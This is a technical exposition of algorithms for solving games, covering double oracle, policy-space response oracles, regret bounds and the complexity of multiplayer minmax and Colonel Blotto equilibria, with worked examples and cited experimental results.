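With one card to come, CFR was more accurate and used less than a tenth of the memory. After the last card, the linear program was about 3,000 times more accurate. The second comparison is somewhat unfair to CFR, because its code was designed for endgames with a card to come. Zhang and Sandholm estimate that it therefore took about 20 times as much time and memory as necessary. Even with 20 times as many iterations, CFR's error would probably remain well above the linear program's, but without the wasted memory it would use about 29 megabytes, a ninth of what the simplex method needs.

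Farina and Sandholm tested larger endgames from a 2017 match in which the poker program Libratus beat four professionals. On a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory, the uncompressed linear program ran out of memory at 96 million nonzero payoffs. With compression, the solver found exact equilibria in all eight endgames, the largest with 479 million nonzero payoffs. Each took between 7 seconds and 3 hours and 17 minutes.

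CFR on a laptop GPU, using the same kind of compression, reached an exploitability of 0.1% to 1% of the pot within 5 to 6 seconds, which is generally good enough to play against top professionals. CFR is therefore the better choice for a program that has to decide during a hand. But the linear program can take extra constraints. By requiring every variable to be 0 or 1, Farina and Sandholm found strategies that never randomize and still guarantee at least 98% of the value.

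## Double oracle: solving with a growing set of stored strategies

A linear program needs the whole game in some form, and learning methods can need many rounds. Double oracle instead solves a series of small linear programs. It stores a few pure strategies for each player and solves the game restricted to them. It then searches the full game for strategies that would do better against that solution, adds them and repeats. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced the method to plan a robot's path through a building where an opponent has hidden sensors.

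### The algorithm on three targets

Each round has three steps:

1. Solve the restricted game with a linear program, which gives a mixed strategy for each player.
2. Compute each player's best response in the full game to the other's mixed strategy.
3. Stop if neither best response improves on the restricted solution. Otherwise, store each best response that is new.

The table shows the three-target game, with worths 6, 4 and 3, when both players start with only A.

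| Round | Stored attacks | Stored posts | Attack probabilities for A, B, C | Guard probabilities for A, B, C | Bounds on the value | New strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 to 4 | attack B |
| 2 | A, B | A | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 to 4 | guard B |
| 3 | A, B | A, B | 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 2.4 to 3 | attack C |
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B | 0, 0, 1 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0 to 3 | guard C |
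| 5 | A, B, C | A, B, C | 2/9, 3/9, 4/9 | 5/9, 3/9, 1/9 | 8/3 to 8/3 | none |

In round 3, both players mix A and B. An attack on the unguarded C earns 3, which is more than the restricted game's value of 2.4, so the program stores that attack. In round 4, no stored post protects C, so the attacker always hits C and the program stores the post at C.

The method saves no work in this game because it ends up storing every strategy. If C were worth only 1, the method would stop in round 3, because attacking C would earn only 1 and guarding C would raise the defender's loss from 2.4 to 4.8. The dominance tests in the second section would also eliminate C, but they require solving one linear program per strategy.

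### Error bounds and termination

The attacker's best response to the defender's mixed strategy earns u, and the defender's best response to the attacker's mixed strategy loses l. As in the first section, the value of the game lies between l and u, and u − l is the exploitability, so the program can stop at any round with a known error.

These bounds also show that the method ends at an equilibrium. Let w be the value of the restricted game. No stored attack earns more than w against the defender's mixed strategy, so if u is greater than w, the attacker's best response is a new strategy. Likewise, if l is less than w, the defender's best response is new. If both best responses are already stored, then l = w = u, and the exploitability is zero.

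Every round except the last adds at least one strategy, so there can be no more additions than strategies missing at the start. *CAP-DO* (2026) gives the same bound for a version that starts with strategies suggested by related games. In an m × n game that starts with one strategy per player, at most m + n − 2 strategies can be added, and the three-target game reaches this limit with four additions.

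Exploitability can rise between rounds. In round 4 of the example, it jumps from 0.6 to 3 because the attacker's new strategy fails completely against a guard at C. A program should therefore keep the best strategy found so far for each player. After round 4, those are still the two from round 3.

### Why a few strategies can be enough

Double oracle saves work only if it stops early, which requires an equilibrium or near-equilibrium with small supports. Several results show that one often exists.

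Earlier sections gave two limits on the number of pure strategies each player needs in an exact equilibrium. In an m × n game, the limit is min(m, n), which is 40 plans for a defender with 10 guards and 40 targets. When payoffs depend only on marginals, the limit is one more than the number of marginals, which is 211 splits in the Blotto game with 20 troops and 10 battlefields.

If a small error is acceptable, short lists of equally likely strategies, like those in the first section, are enough in every zero-sum game. Lipton and Young's proof draws the list at random. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the row player has an equilibrium strategy x. Draw k pure strategies at random from x, and then play each strategy on this list with probability 1/k. Against any one column, the expected payoff of a random draw is at least the value v. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the average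 over the list falls more than ε below v is at most e^(−2kε²). With n columns, the chance that this happens for any of them is at most n × e^(−2kε²), which is less than 1 if

k > ln n / (2ε²).

Some list of that length must therefore guarantee at least v − ε. For the Blotto game with ε = 0.05, that length is 3,224, so the structural limit of 211 is tighter. The lists of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta in the second section also work for games that are not zero-sum. They are longer because both players' strategies must be close to best responses.

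These theorems prove that small sets exist, but double oracle may not find them. It can also need more strategies than an equilibrium's support contains. Suppose C is worth exactly 2.4 and double oracle has stored all three attacks and the posts A and B. These strategies include an equilibrium of the full game, in which the attacker hits A and B with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. But always attacking C also earns 2.4 against the stored posts, so the linear program may return that strategy instead. It earns nothing against a guard at C, so double oracle then has to store C as a third post.

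Equilibrium supports can also be large. *Online Double Oracle* (Dinh, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof that in symmetric games with random payoffs, the expected support contains about half of all strategies. Double oracle has no advantage over a single linear program on such games.

### Memory and cost per round

A program that starts with one strategy per player has at most t strategies per player in round t, so its restricted matrix has at most t × t entries. After 140 rounds, the matrix takes up at most 157 kilobytes. An interior-point method needs about 3.7 million multiplications per iteration at that size, so solving the whole linear program takes a small fraction of a second.

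The stored strategies can take up more memory than the matrix, depending on how the program represents them. A guard plan for 40 targets fits in 5 bytes. In the robot problem, McMahan and colleagues stored each sensor placement as a list of costs, one for each of 16 moves from every cell of a 269 × 226 grid. Thirty-two of these lists took up about 236 megabytes.

Most of the running time goes into computing best responses. The robot's oracle, Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, took at least 90% of it. If a game has no structure to exploit, the program has to compute the payoff of every pure strategy against the opponent's mixture. With n pure strategies and s strategies in the mixture, this takes s × n multiplications, fewer than a full matrix-vector product when s is small.

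### Robots and supply routes

In the robot game, the opponent places one sensor and the robot chooses a path. The robot's cost is the distance it travels plus a penalty for every cell it enters in view of the sensor. McMahan and colleagues compared double oracle with a linear program solved with CPLEX, a commercial solver. The linear program was already compact because its size depends on the number of cells and moves, not the number of paths. They ran both on a 1 GHz machine with 512 megabytes of memory.

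| Grid | Sensor placements | Linear program | Double oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 × 45 | 32 | 56.8 s | 1.9 s | 15 |
| 54 × 45 | 328 | 104.2 s | 8.4 s | 47 |
| 94 × 79 | 136 | 2,835 s | 10.5 s | 30 |
| 135 × 113 | 32 | 1,266 s | 10.2 s | 14 |
| 135 × 113 | 92 | 8,713 s | 18.3 s | 30 |

The solver ran low on memory on at least some of the last three problems, which exaggerates the gap. On the first two, double oracle was still 30 and 12 times faster. It is faster because Dijkstra's algorithm finds a path much more quickly than a general solver can solve the same network as a linear program.

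The solutions also used few placements. In a game with 32 possible placements, the opponent's strategy put 99% of its probability on four of them. With 328 placements, the program stopped after 47 rounds, so it had stored at most 47 of them.

Double oracle also works when both players have too many strategies to list. *Contested Route Planning* (Černý, Iyengar and Kroer, 2025) studies a vehicle that must cross a road network while an adversary attacks road segments within a fixed budget. The vehicle incurs a travel cost for each segment it uses, plus a penalty if that segment is attacked.

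Both best responses are standard problems. The vehicle's is a shortest-path problem in which each segment's length is its travel cost plus its penalty times the probability of an attack there. The adversary's is a knapsack problem, which means finding the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. Each segment's value is its penalty times the probability that the vehicle uses it, and its weight is the cost of attacking it. Knapsack is NP-hard in general, but dynamic programming solves it quickly when the costs are small whole numbers.

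The table gives the results for the largest attack budget tested. The program stopped when exploitability fell to 0.1, a tenth of the penalty for an attack on an ordinary segment.

| Route | Road segments | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kramatorsk to Niu-York, Ukraine | 18,110 | 49 | 2.7 s |
| Miramar to Carlsbad, California | 28,316 | 99 | 8.8 s |
| Twentynine Palms to Carlsbad, California | 158,676 | 140 | 84 s |

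Each round adds at most one route, so even on the largest map the vehicle's support is no larger than about 140 routes. At one bit per road segment, 140 routes take up less than 3 megabytes. A stronger adversary makes the game harder to solve; on the Ukrainian map, raising the attack budget from 1 to 6 increased the number of rounds from 19 to 49.

On the way from Miramar to Carlsbad, a vehicle that always took the fastest road would get through 3% of the time against the largest budget, while one that randomized its route using the computed mixture would get through about 70% of the time.

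### Games that need exponentially many rounds

Double oracle often stops after tens or hundreds of rounds even in very large games, but no general theorem guarantees this. In *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2024) constructed games with short descriptions in which the number of rounds grows exponentially.

The main example is a bigger-number game. Two players each choose a whole number from 0 to n − 1, and the player with the higher number wins 1 point, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one. Both players should choose n − 1, so the equilibrium has a support of one strategy per player. But if both start with 0, the best response is 1, which earns the bonus. The best response to 1 is 2, and so on. The largest stored number never rises by more than one per round. From random starting numbers, the method takes at least about n/3 rounds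 on average, and the strategies remain far from an equilibrium until the end.

The game has a short description even when n is very large. With n = 2^k, the players choose their numbers one binary digit at a time without seeing each other's digits. A referee needs only a few states per digit to remember whether the numbers are equal so far, whether one could still end up exactly one ahead of the other, or whether the winner and the margin are already clear. With 20 digits, or about a million numbers, the method needs about 350,000 rounds on average.

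In the bigger-number game, ties play no role, because the best response and the restricted equilibrium are unique in every round. Other examples depend on ties:

| Game with 2^k strategies per player | Smallest equilibrium support | Assumptions | Rounds | Error until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a string of k digits | order 2^k | none | order 2^k for an exact solution | falls like 1/rounds |
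| Bigger number with bonus | 1 | random start | order 2^k | constant |
| Bigger number without bonus | 1 | random start, worst-case best responses | 2^k − 1 | constant |
| Matching pennies in one of k positions | 2 | worst-case start, best responses and restricted equilibria | at least 2^(k−1) | 2/k |

Without the bonus, every larger number is a best response, so the exponential bound holds only if the oracle always returns the next number up. If it chose at random among the larger numbers, each choice would skip half of the remaining ones on average, and a game with a million numbers would take about 14 rounds.

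The last game in the table is a small game tree. Chance picks one of k positions. In the first position, the players play matching pennies, in which one wins if their choices match and the other if they differ. In the other positions, the first player can guarantee a win by choosing 1. The second player has many plans that differ only in positions where the choice does not matter. If ties between best responses are broken in the worst way, double oracle stores these plans one after another, even though they do not improve the player's payoff. Storing a best response only if it gains more than a fixed amount prevents this, but does not help in the bigger-number games, where every new strategy brings a large gain.

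Zhang and Sandholm's exponential bounds for game trees assume worst-case tie-breaking. These bounds leave open whether double oracle can take exponentially many rounds on a tree with ordinary tie-breaking. Variants that add single moves or sequences of moves instead of whole plans always finish in a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the tree.

### Trained policies as stored strategies

In many games, no exact best-response oracle is available. In 2017, Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which replace the exact oracle with reinforcement learning, training a neural network by having it play many games. Each trained network, called a policy, is stored as a strategy, and the program estimates each entry of the restricted matrix by simulating games between two policies. Dinh and colleagues cite a distributed version that handled a game of size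 10⁵⁰.

Training makes each round require far more computation, and the stored set needs much more memory. A network with ten million parameters takes 40 megabytes, so a thousand take 40 gigabytes. Some versions save memory by using one network for all policies, with an extra input that selects the policy.

Frost, Amir and Bopardikar (2026), in *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag*, use a learned oracle in a game where each team's agents move by fixed rules. The defending team chooses only which part of the map each of its agents sees. With d defenders and V locations, there are up to 2^(dV) such choices, or about 10¹²⁰ for two defenders and 200 locations. Since each payoff requires simulated games, the program stores the payoffs of every new choice against all the attackers' policies. On a street map with 200 locations, the method cut the expected number of captured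 flags from 2 to 0.

A learned response may be worse than the best response. Dinh and colleagues prove that if every response is within ε of the best, double oracle ends at an ε-equilibrium. In practice, ε is usually unknown, and the program may stop because training missed a better strategy.

PSRO programs also differ in how they choose the mixture of stored policies that the next policy trains against, which may be the restricted equilibrium, equal probabilities or some other mixture. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove a worst-case result for rules that use only the payoffs among stored strategies. For any such rule, any starting strategy and any N, there is a symmetric N × N game in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after storing all N strategies, even if every best response is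 exact.

The proof builds the payoff matrix as the method runs. The rule's mixture depends only on payoffs that are already fixed, so the payoffs of the next strategy can depend on that mixture. The proof chooses them so that the new strategy is the best response to the current mixture, was not a best response to any earlier mixture, and beats every strategy so far. Farkas' lemma, a result about linear inequalities, shows that such payoffs exist as long as no stored strategy does well enough against the mixture. The last strategy beats all the others, so always playing it is an equilibrium, which the method reaches only after finding every other strategy. If the construction cannot continue, the rule has stopped producing new responses and never reaches an equilibrium. Double oracle always converges, so its worst case is storing every strategy, as in the bigger-number game with both players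 starting at 0.

A rule designed for one of these games needs at most S + 2 additions to solve it, where S is the number of strategies in the equilibrium's support, but it requires payoffs from outside the restricted game. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for a practical way to use such information. They measure a stored set by its population exploitability, the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the stored strategies has in the full game.

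In round 4 of the three-target example, the restricted equilibrium has an exploitability of 3 because the attacker always hits C. But other mixtures of the stored strategies do much better than the ones the linear program chose. The stored attacks can guarantee 8/3 and the stored posts can hold the loss to 3, so the population exploitability is only 1/3.

Global PSRO trains responses to several mixtures and estimates the population exploitability that would result from adding each one. It then stores the candidate with the lowest estimate, along with the response it trained while making that estimate. On the 13-card version of Goofspiel, a bidding game, all methods had the same budget of 153.6 million simulated steps. Global PSRO reached an estimated population exploitability of 0.046, compared with 0.193 for PSRO with restricted equilibria and 0.132 for the best of the other methods. In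 Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, using the restricted equilibrium worked at least as well, since a few strategies soon cover most of the game.

### Adding strategies during learning

When the restricted matrix consists of noisy estimates, solving it exactly in every round may be pointless. Dinh and colleagues' online double oracle instead runs multiplicative weights on the stored strategies. After each round of play, the algorithm computes a best response to the opponent's average strategy since the last addition. If that response is new, the algorithm stores it and restarts learning with equal weights.

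Suppose a player ends up with k strategies and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. In a phase of L rounds, multiplicative weights has regret at most √(L ln k / 2). There are at most k phases, and the sum of their regret bounds is largest when all phases are equally long, so the total regret over T rounds is at most √(Tk ln k / 2). If both players store k strategies, the exploitability of their average strategies is at most √(2k ln k / T).

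This bound does not depend on the number of pure strategies N, but that rarely reduces the number of rounds. Multiplicative weights on the full game has a bound of √(2 ln N / T), which is larger only if ln N exceeds k ln k. For the Blotto game with 10,015,005 splits, online double oracle has the smaller bound only if it stores at most 7 strategies. Its main advantage is that it updates k weights per round instead of N.

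No one has proved a useful upper limit on k. In experiments on random games with a fixed number of columns, Dinh and colleagues found that k grew at first as they added rows, then leveled off at a value that depended on the size of the equilibrium support.

The factor ln k comes from the resets, which discard what the program has learned about the old strategies. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) avoids resets by giving each new strategy the weight it would have had if the program had stored it from the start. This takes little extra computation, because a strategy's total past payoff is the number of rounds times its payoff against the opponent's average strategy. The program only has to store that average.

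Suppose the attacker in the three-target game has learned for 20 rounds with attacks A and B and a step size of 0.1, and the defender has guarded A 55% of the time and B 45%. Against that average, A earns 2.7, B earns 2.2 and C would have earned 3. The weights of A and B are e^5.4 and e^4.4, so the attacker plays them with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27. The new attack on C gets the weight e^6:

| | A | B | C |
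|---|---|---|---|
| Before the addition | 0.73 | 0.27 | not stored |
| After an equal reset | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| With the reconstructed weight | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.57 |

The ratio between A and B remains the same, and C becomes the most likely attack at once.

The regret bound for this method follows the proof for multiplicative weights, which tracks the sum of all weights. Adding a strategy raises this sum. If the new strategy takes a share q of the probability, the logarithm of the sum rises by ln(1/(1 − q)), which Wang and colleagues call the insertion cost. In the example, q is 0.57 and the cost is 0.85. If a player starts with one strategy, all the insertion costs add up to I, and payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the regret against the stored strategies is at most

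I/η + ηT/2.

If I is at most ck for some constant c, a suitable step size gives an exploitability of at most 2√(2ck/T), which is proportional to √(k/T). This condition holds if new strategies never take more than a fixed share of the probability, such as 90%. If they take almost all of it, the amount each addition can contribute to I has no upper limit.

Wang and colleagues measured the insertion costs but did not prove a limit on them. In Leduc poker, the total never exceeded 1.03 per stored strategy. Equal resets would give a much larger total of ln 1 + ln 2 + … + ln k, which is about 3.9 per strategy for the roughly 130 strategies stored in that game. The saving was small in random 250 × 250 matrix games, where the measured total reached 3.96 per strategy and equal resets would give at most 4.5. The experiments used one fixed step size and at most 65,536 rounds, so the condition could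 still fail in longer runs or with the step size that the theorem requires.

The √(k/T) bound also covers only deviations to stored strategies. Exploitability in the full game includes any further gain from strategies the program has not found. Computing one more best response per player measures that further gain.

After a long run, the reconstructed weights can put nearly all the probability on one strategy. A discounted version therefore divides the exponents by a constant β. The table compares the methods after 200 exact best-response computations per player. The error is half the exploitability, with the largest payoff scaled to 1. The last column uses the best β for each game, chosen after seeing the results.

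| Game | Double oracle | Online, equal resets | Virtual | Virtual, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Goofspiel, 4 cards | 0.012 | 0.172 | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Blotto, 10 troops on 3 battlefields | about 0 | 0.026 | 0.092 | 0.009 |
| Liar's dice, one five-sided die each | 0.104 | 0.333 | 0.249 | 0.248 |

The original double oracle has the lowest error in all four games. Dinh and colleagues reported that the online method was better, but in their matrix games they solved each restricted game with multiplicative weights and counted every update. They also found the online method ahead in poker when they counted best responses. The online version in the table differs from theirs because it responds to the opponent's average strategy over the whole run, not just the current phase.

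Errors in the best responses change the ranking of the online methods. When Wang and colleagues replaced 10% of the moves in each best response with random ones, the virtual method had a larger error than equal resets in Leduc poker (0.031 against 0.022) and in Goofspiel (0.300 against 0.208). Dividing the exponents by 50 gave the lowest errors in both games, 0.017 in Leduc poker and 0.155 in Goofspiel. The right discount depends on the game, and they have no rule for choosing it in advance.

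## Games with more than two players

All the methods so far assume two sides, each acting as a single player. Adding a third independent player makes computation harder in two ways.

With n players who have m pure strategies each, the payoff table has mⁿ entries, so it grows exponentially with the number of players. At ten strategies per player, that is 100 entries for two players, 1,000 for three and 10 billion for ten. The table for the game with 9,880 guard plans per side took 0.78 gigabytes, and a third player with as many plans would raise that to 7.7 terabytes. As with two players, a short description of the game can make it unnecessary to store the full table. For example, in *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games*, Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2023) consider only games in which a program can compute any expected payoff in polynomial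 time without the table.

The other difficulty is that finding an equilibrium is no longer a linear problem, or even a convex one. This is true with just three players who have two strategies each. In a two-player game, the expected payoff of each pure strategy is linear in the opponent's probabilities, so a linear program can find an equilibrium. If two opponents randomize independently, the probability of each pair of choices is a product of two unknowns.

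Requiring payoffs to add up to zero does not by itself make games with more than two players easy to solve. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player who has only one strategy and receives minus the sum of the other two payoffs. The first two players face the same problem as before, so three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard to solve as general two-player games.

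### Two opponents who cannot coordinate

Suppose Player 1 and two opponents each pick a bit, 0 or 1. Player 1 scores 1 unless both opponents pick the opposite bit, and the opponents try to minimize that score.

| | Opponents pick 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks 0** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Player 1 picks 1** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the opponents can coordinate, they toss one coin and both pick the bit it shows. Player 1 then scores 1/2 on average with either bit. Player 1 can also guarantee 1/2 by picking at random, so 1/2 is the value of the game between Player 1 and a coordinated pair.

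Now suppose the opponents must randomize independently, picking 1 with probabilities p and q. Player 1's expected score is 1 − pq for picking 0 and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) for picking 1, so the opponents want both pq and (1 − p)(1 − q) to be large. The product of these two terms is at most 1/16, because p(1 − p) and q(1 − q) are each at most 1/4. The smaller term is therefore at most 1/4, and the opponents can hold Player 1 to 3/4 at best. They do this with p = q = 1/2, when they pick different bits half the time and Player 1 scores with either choice.

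Player 1's minmax value is 3/4. This is the lowest expected payoff the other players can hold Player 1 to when they randomize independently and Player 1 plays a best response. Player 1's maxmin value is the most Player 1 can guarantee by committing to a mixed strategy first. It is only 1/2, because opponents who know Player 1's probabilities can agree, without randomizing, on the pair of bits that is worst for Player 1. The minimax theorem makes these values equal in a two-player game, but with three players they can differ, so it can matter who commits first.

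The maxmin value is still easy to compute with a linear program that has one constraint for each combination of the opponents' choices. The solution is the value against coordinated opponents. The minmax value is harder to compute. It matters in repeated games, where players can sustain cooperation by threatening to hold any deviating player to their minmax value. It is also the lowest payoff to which a team can hold an opponent when its members cannot synchronize their choices, such as patrols without radio contact. The best independent strategies for a team form a team-maxmin equilibrium, a concept that Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller introduced in 1997.

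*Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2017) measures how much a team can lose when its members don't coordinate. Suppose the teammates and one adversary each pick one of m numbers, and the team scores 1 if all its members pick the adversary's number. With n players in total, a coordinated team scores 1/m on average and an independent team scores 1/m^(n−1), which is smaller by a factor of m^(n−2). With ten numbers and three teammates, the averages are 1/10 and 1/1,000. In the bit game, the opponents win 1/2 of the time with coordination and 1/4 without it, the same factor of 2 as the formula gives for m = 2 and n = 3.

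If payoffs are nonnegative, the loss is at most a factor of m^(n−2). To convert the best coordinated strategy into independent ones, one teammate plays each action with its overall probability in that strategy, and every other teammate picks uniformly from the actions they use in it. Each combination of actions then keeps at least 1/m^(n−2) of its original probability. This conversion is fast, but the guarantee is weak for large m or n.

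To improve on it, a program could repeatedly solve a linear program for one teammate while holding the others fixed. Basilico and colleagues include such a method among their algorithms, but it can get stuck. If both opponents in the bit game always pick 1, Player 1 picks 1 and scores every time. Neither opponent can lower that score alone, because Player 1 still scores when the opponents' bits differ. Each linear program finds no improvement, although changing both strategies together would cut the score from 1 to 3/4.

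### How hard the minmax value is

With more than two players, the minmax value can be irrational even when every payoff is 0 or 1. *Approximability and Parameterized Complexity of Minmax Values* (Hansen, Hansen and colleagues, 2008) gives an example in which two opponents each pick a bit, and Player 1 bets that the first opponent picked 0, that the second did, or that both picked 1. A correct bet pays 1 and a wrong one pays 0. If each opponent independently picks 1 with probability p, the expected payoffs of the three bets are 1 − p, 1 − p and p². These are equal when p = (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618, and the minmax value is (3 − √5)/2, about 0.382. A linear program with rational data always has a rational solution, so no linear program with this game's payoffs as data can have that value.

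Three-player games in which Player 1 has two strategies and every payoff is 0 or 1 are an exception. Hansen and colleagues show that the minmax value of such a game is always 0, 1/2, 3/4 or 1, however many strategies the opponents have, and that a program can find it in time proportional to the size of the payoff table.

Deciding exactly whether a three-player minmax value is at most 0 is complete for the existential theory of the reals. This class consists of the problems that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalog of such problems, credits the result to Hansen, whose work on it first appeared in *The Real Computational Complexity of Minmax Value and Equilibrium Refinements* (2017).

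Approximating the minmax value is also hard. In *The Myth of the Folk Theorem*, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007) proved that for three players with n strategies each and payoffs of 0 and 1, computing it to within 3/n² is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Their proof converts the question of whether a graph can be colored with three colors, so that no two neighboring nodes share a color, into a question about the minmax value of such a game.

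In the game they construct, two partners each name a node and a color, and a guesser names one partner and a node. The guesser wins if any of these things happens:

- The partners named the same node with different colors.
- They named neighboring nodes with the same color.
- The partner whom the guesser named chose the node that the guesser named.

Let the graph have N nodes. If it has a valid coloring, the partners can memorize it, and each can name a random node with its color. They never contradict each other, so the guesser wins with probability 1/N. If no valid coloring exists, the guesser wins with probability at least 1/N + 1/(3N²), because a partner who favors some node is easier to guess, and partners who both spread their choices almost evenly contradict each other too often to hold the guesser to 1/N. Computing the guesser's winning probability precisely enough to distinguish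 the two cases therefore determines whether the graph has a valid coloring.

This game is hard only because the partners act independently. If they could coordinate, they would draw one node and one color at random and both name them. They would never contradict each other, and the guesser would win with probability 1/N on every graph. The payoff table is also small, with 18 million entries for a graph of 100 nodes.

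The problem remains NP-hard when the allowed error is larger than 3/n², which is tiny in a large game. Hansen and colleagues point out that copying every strategy many times increases n without changing the minmax value, so the problem is NP-hard even to within 1/n^c, for any constant c > 0.

For a fixed error, they give an algorithm that is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential. It relies on the short lists of equally likely strategies from the first section. If one opponent's optimal strategy is fixed, Player 1 and the other opponent are left with a two-player game, so that opponent can use a short list and lose at most ε. Fixing that list and repeating the argument for the first opponent brings the total loss to at most 2ε. The algorithm tries all pairs of lists and keeps the best.

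This search is mainly of theoretical interest. Basilico and colleagues calculate that with two teammates, ten actions each and an error of 0.1, it must check more than 2⁸⁷ combinations. Hansen and colleagues left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can reach some fixed error, such as 0.01. Later work gave evidence that none can reach a fixed error below about 0.19, because such an algorithm could also detect groups of fully connected nodes hidden in random graphs, which researchers believe is hard.

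The problem is easier if Player 1 has only a few strategies, say k. Each opponent then needs at most k strategies, again by the argument of fixing one opponent at a time. A program can go through all pairs of supports of size k and solve a small system of polynomial inequalities for each. For k = 2 and 1,000 strategies per opponent, that is about 250 billion pairs. The running time grows like n raised to a multiple of k. Hansen and colleagues show that a much better exponent would also give a much faster algorithm for finding cliques of size k in graphs, and no one has found one even though that problem is well studied.

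### Nash equilibria between teams

A Nash equilibrium requires less than a minmax strategy, only that no single player can gain by deviating alone. In the bit game, all three players always picking 1 is a Nash equilibrium, although the opponents never win and could win a quarter of the time. Finding a Nash equilibrium can be easier than finding the best one, and how much easier depends on the team sizes.

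The results use two complexity classes, CLS and PPAD. CLS (continuous local search) contains problems such as finding a point where small moves no longer improve a smooth function, which is the goal of gradient descent. PPAD contains problems whose solutions must exist because a path through an enormous graph has to end somewhere. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is PPAD-complete. Every problem in CLS is also in PPAD, and no one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the hardest problems in either class.

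| Teams | Finding a Nash equilibrium | Required accuracy ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 1 | Polynomial | Exact |
| 2 or more against 1 | CLS-complete | Exponentially small |
| 2 or more against 2 or more | PPAD-complete | 1/polynomial |

For a team playing against one adversary, Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2023) give an algorithm that finds an approximate equilibrium with error ε in time polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/ε. The algorithm treats the team's loss against the adversary's best response as a function of the teammates' separate strategies, and it adjusts those strategies in small steps to reduce this loss. When no small step reduces it further, a linear program finds a mixed strategy for the adversary that completes the approximate equilibrium. An error of 0.01 is therefore feasible, but each further digit of accuracy multiplies the running time.

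The same paper had proved that the problem is in CLS, and an earlier result made it CLS-complete for large teams. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) showed that it is CLS-complete even with two teammates. Without an adversary, two teammates could pick the largest entry in their payoff table. In the games used for the proof, the adversary penalizes any difference between the teammates' strategies, so they have to find a good strategy that both can use, which is a CLS-complete problem. The 2025 paper also constructs a two-against-one game whose only Nash equilibrium has irrational probabilities.

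*The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding an ε-approximate equilibrium between two teams of two is PPAD-complete, even when ε only has to be as small as one over a polynomial in the size of the game. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the game and 1/ε, as is possible with one adversary, would therefore solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time. The 2023 method fails with two adversaries because its linear program would return a probability for each pair of their actions, and two players who randomize independently generally cannot reproduce those probabilities. Whether reaching a fixed error such as 0.01 is also hard for two small teams remains open.

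### Colonel Blotto with several players

The two-player Blotto game has a compact linear program, but elections and markets often have more than two competitors, who may value the battlefields differently. *The Complexity of Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Games with Player-Specific Values* (Bichler and Ghosh, 2026) studies this version under the usual rule that players who tie for the most troops on a battlefield split its value equally.

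In Colonel Blotto games with many players, finding an approximate Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even if every player has only three troops. With three troops and 40 battlefields, a player has 11,480 pure strategies, which a program can easily list. The hardness therefore comes from the interaction between players, whose number grows with the size of the instance in the proof. If every player has one troop, a program can find an equilibrium in pure strategies in polynomial time, because each player only chooses a battlefield and cares only about how many others choose it. The case of two troops is open.

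In October 2026, Pollatos and Kontogiannis proved that five players are enough for PPAD-hardness under equal splitting. Two of the five represent the players of an arbitrary two-player game, and each choice in that game corresponds to one way of distributing troops. The other three players make every other distribution unprofitable for these two. The number of troops is no longer fixed at three, but it stays polynomial in the size of the game.

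A different rule for ties makes the problem easy. Suppose every player who ties for the most troops on a battlefield receives its full value, and nobody receives anything for a battlefield without troops. A player with the largest budget, say 8 troops for 5 battlefields, puts one troop on each battlefield except the first and the remaining 4 on the first. Any other player can then obtain a battlefield by matching the number of troops there in the allocation (4, 1, 1, 1, 1).

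A player with 5 troops can then sensibly buy either the four cheap battlefields or the first one and the best of the cheap ones. If this player values the battlefields at 10, 3, 3, 2 and 2, the first option is worth 10 and the second 13. Every other player makes the same comparison, which takes little more than sorting a list. The player who set the prices already receives the full value of every battlefield and cannot do better. If the largest budget is smaller than the number of battlefields, each player puts one troop on each of their favorites.

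Under equal splitting, anyone who matches a price takes part of the price setter's payoff. The price setter may then want to move troops elsewhere, in which case the prices no longer hold.

Other rules for ties can make the problem harder. Bichler and Ghosh show that if a tie may favor some players over others, finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard even when every player has one troop and all players agree on the battlefields' values.

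### What no-regret learners reach

No-regret learning works with any number of players, since each player only needs to know what each of their own strategies would have earned. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average strategies approach a minimax equilibrium. With three or more players, low regret leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over combinations of all players' choices such that no player would earn more on average by committing to one fixed strategy before the draw while the others play the strategies drawn for them.

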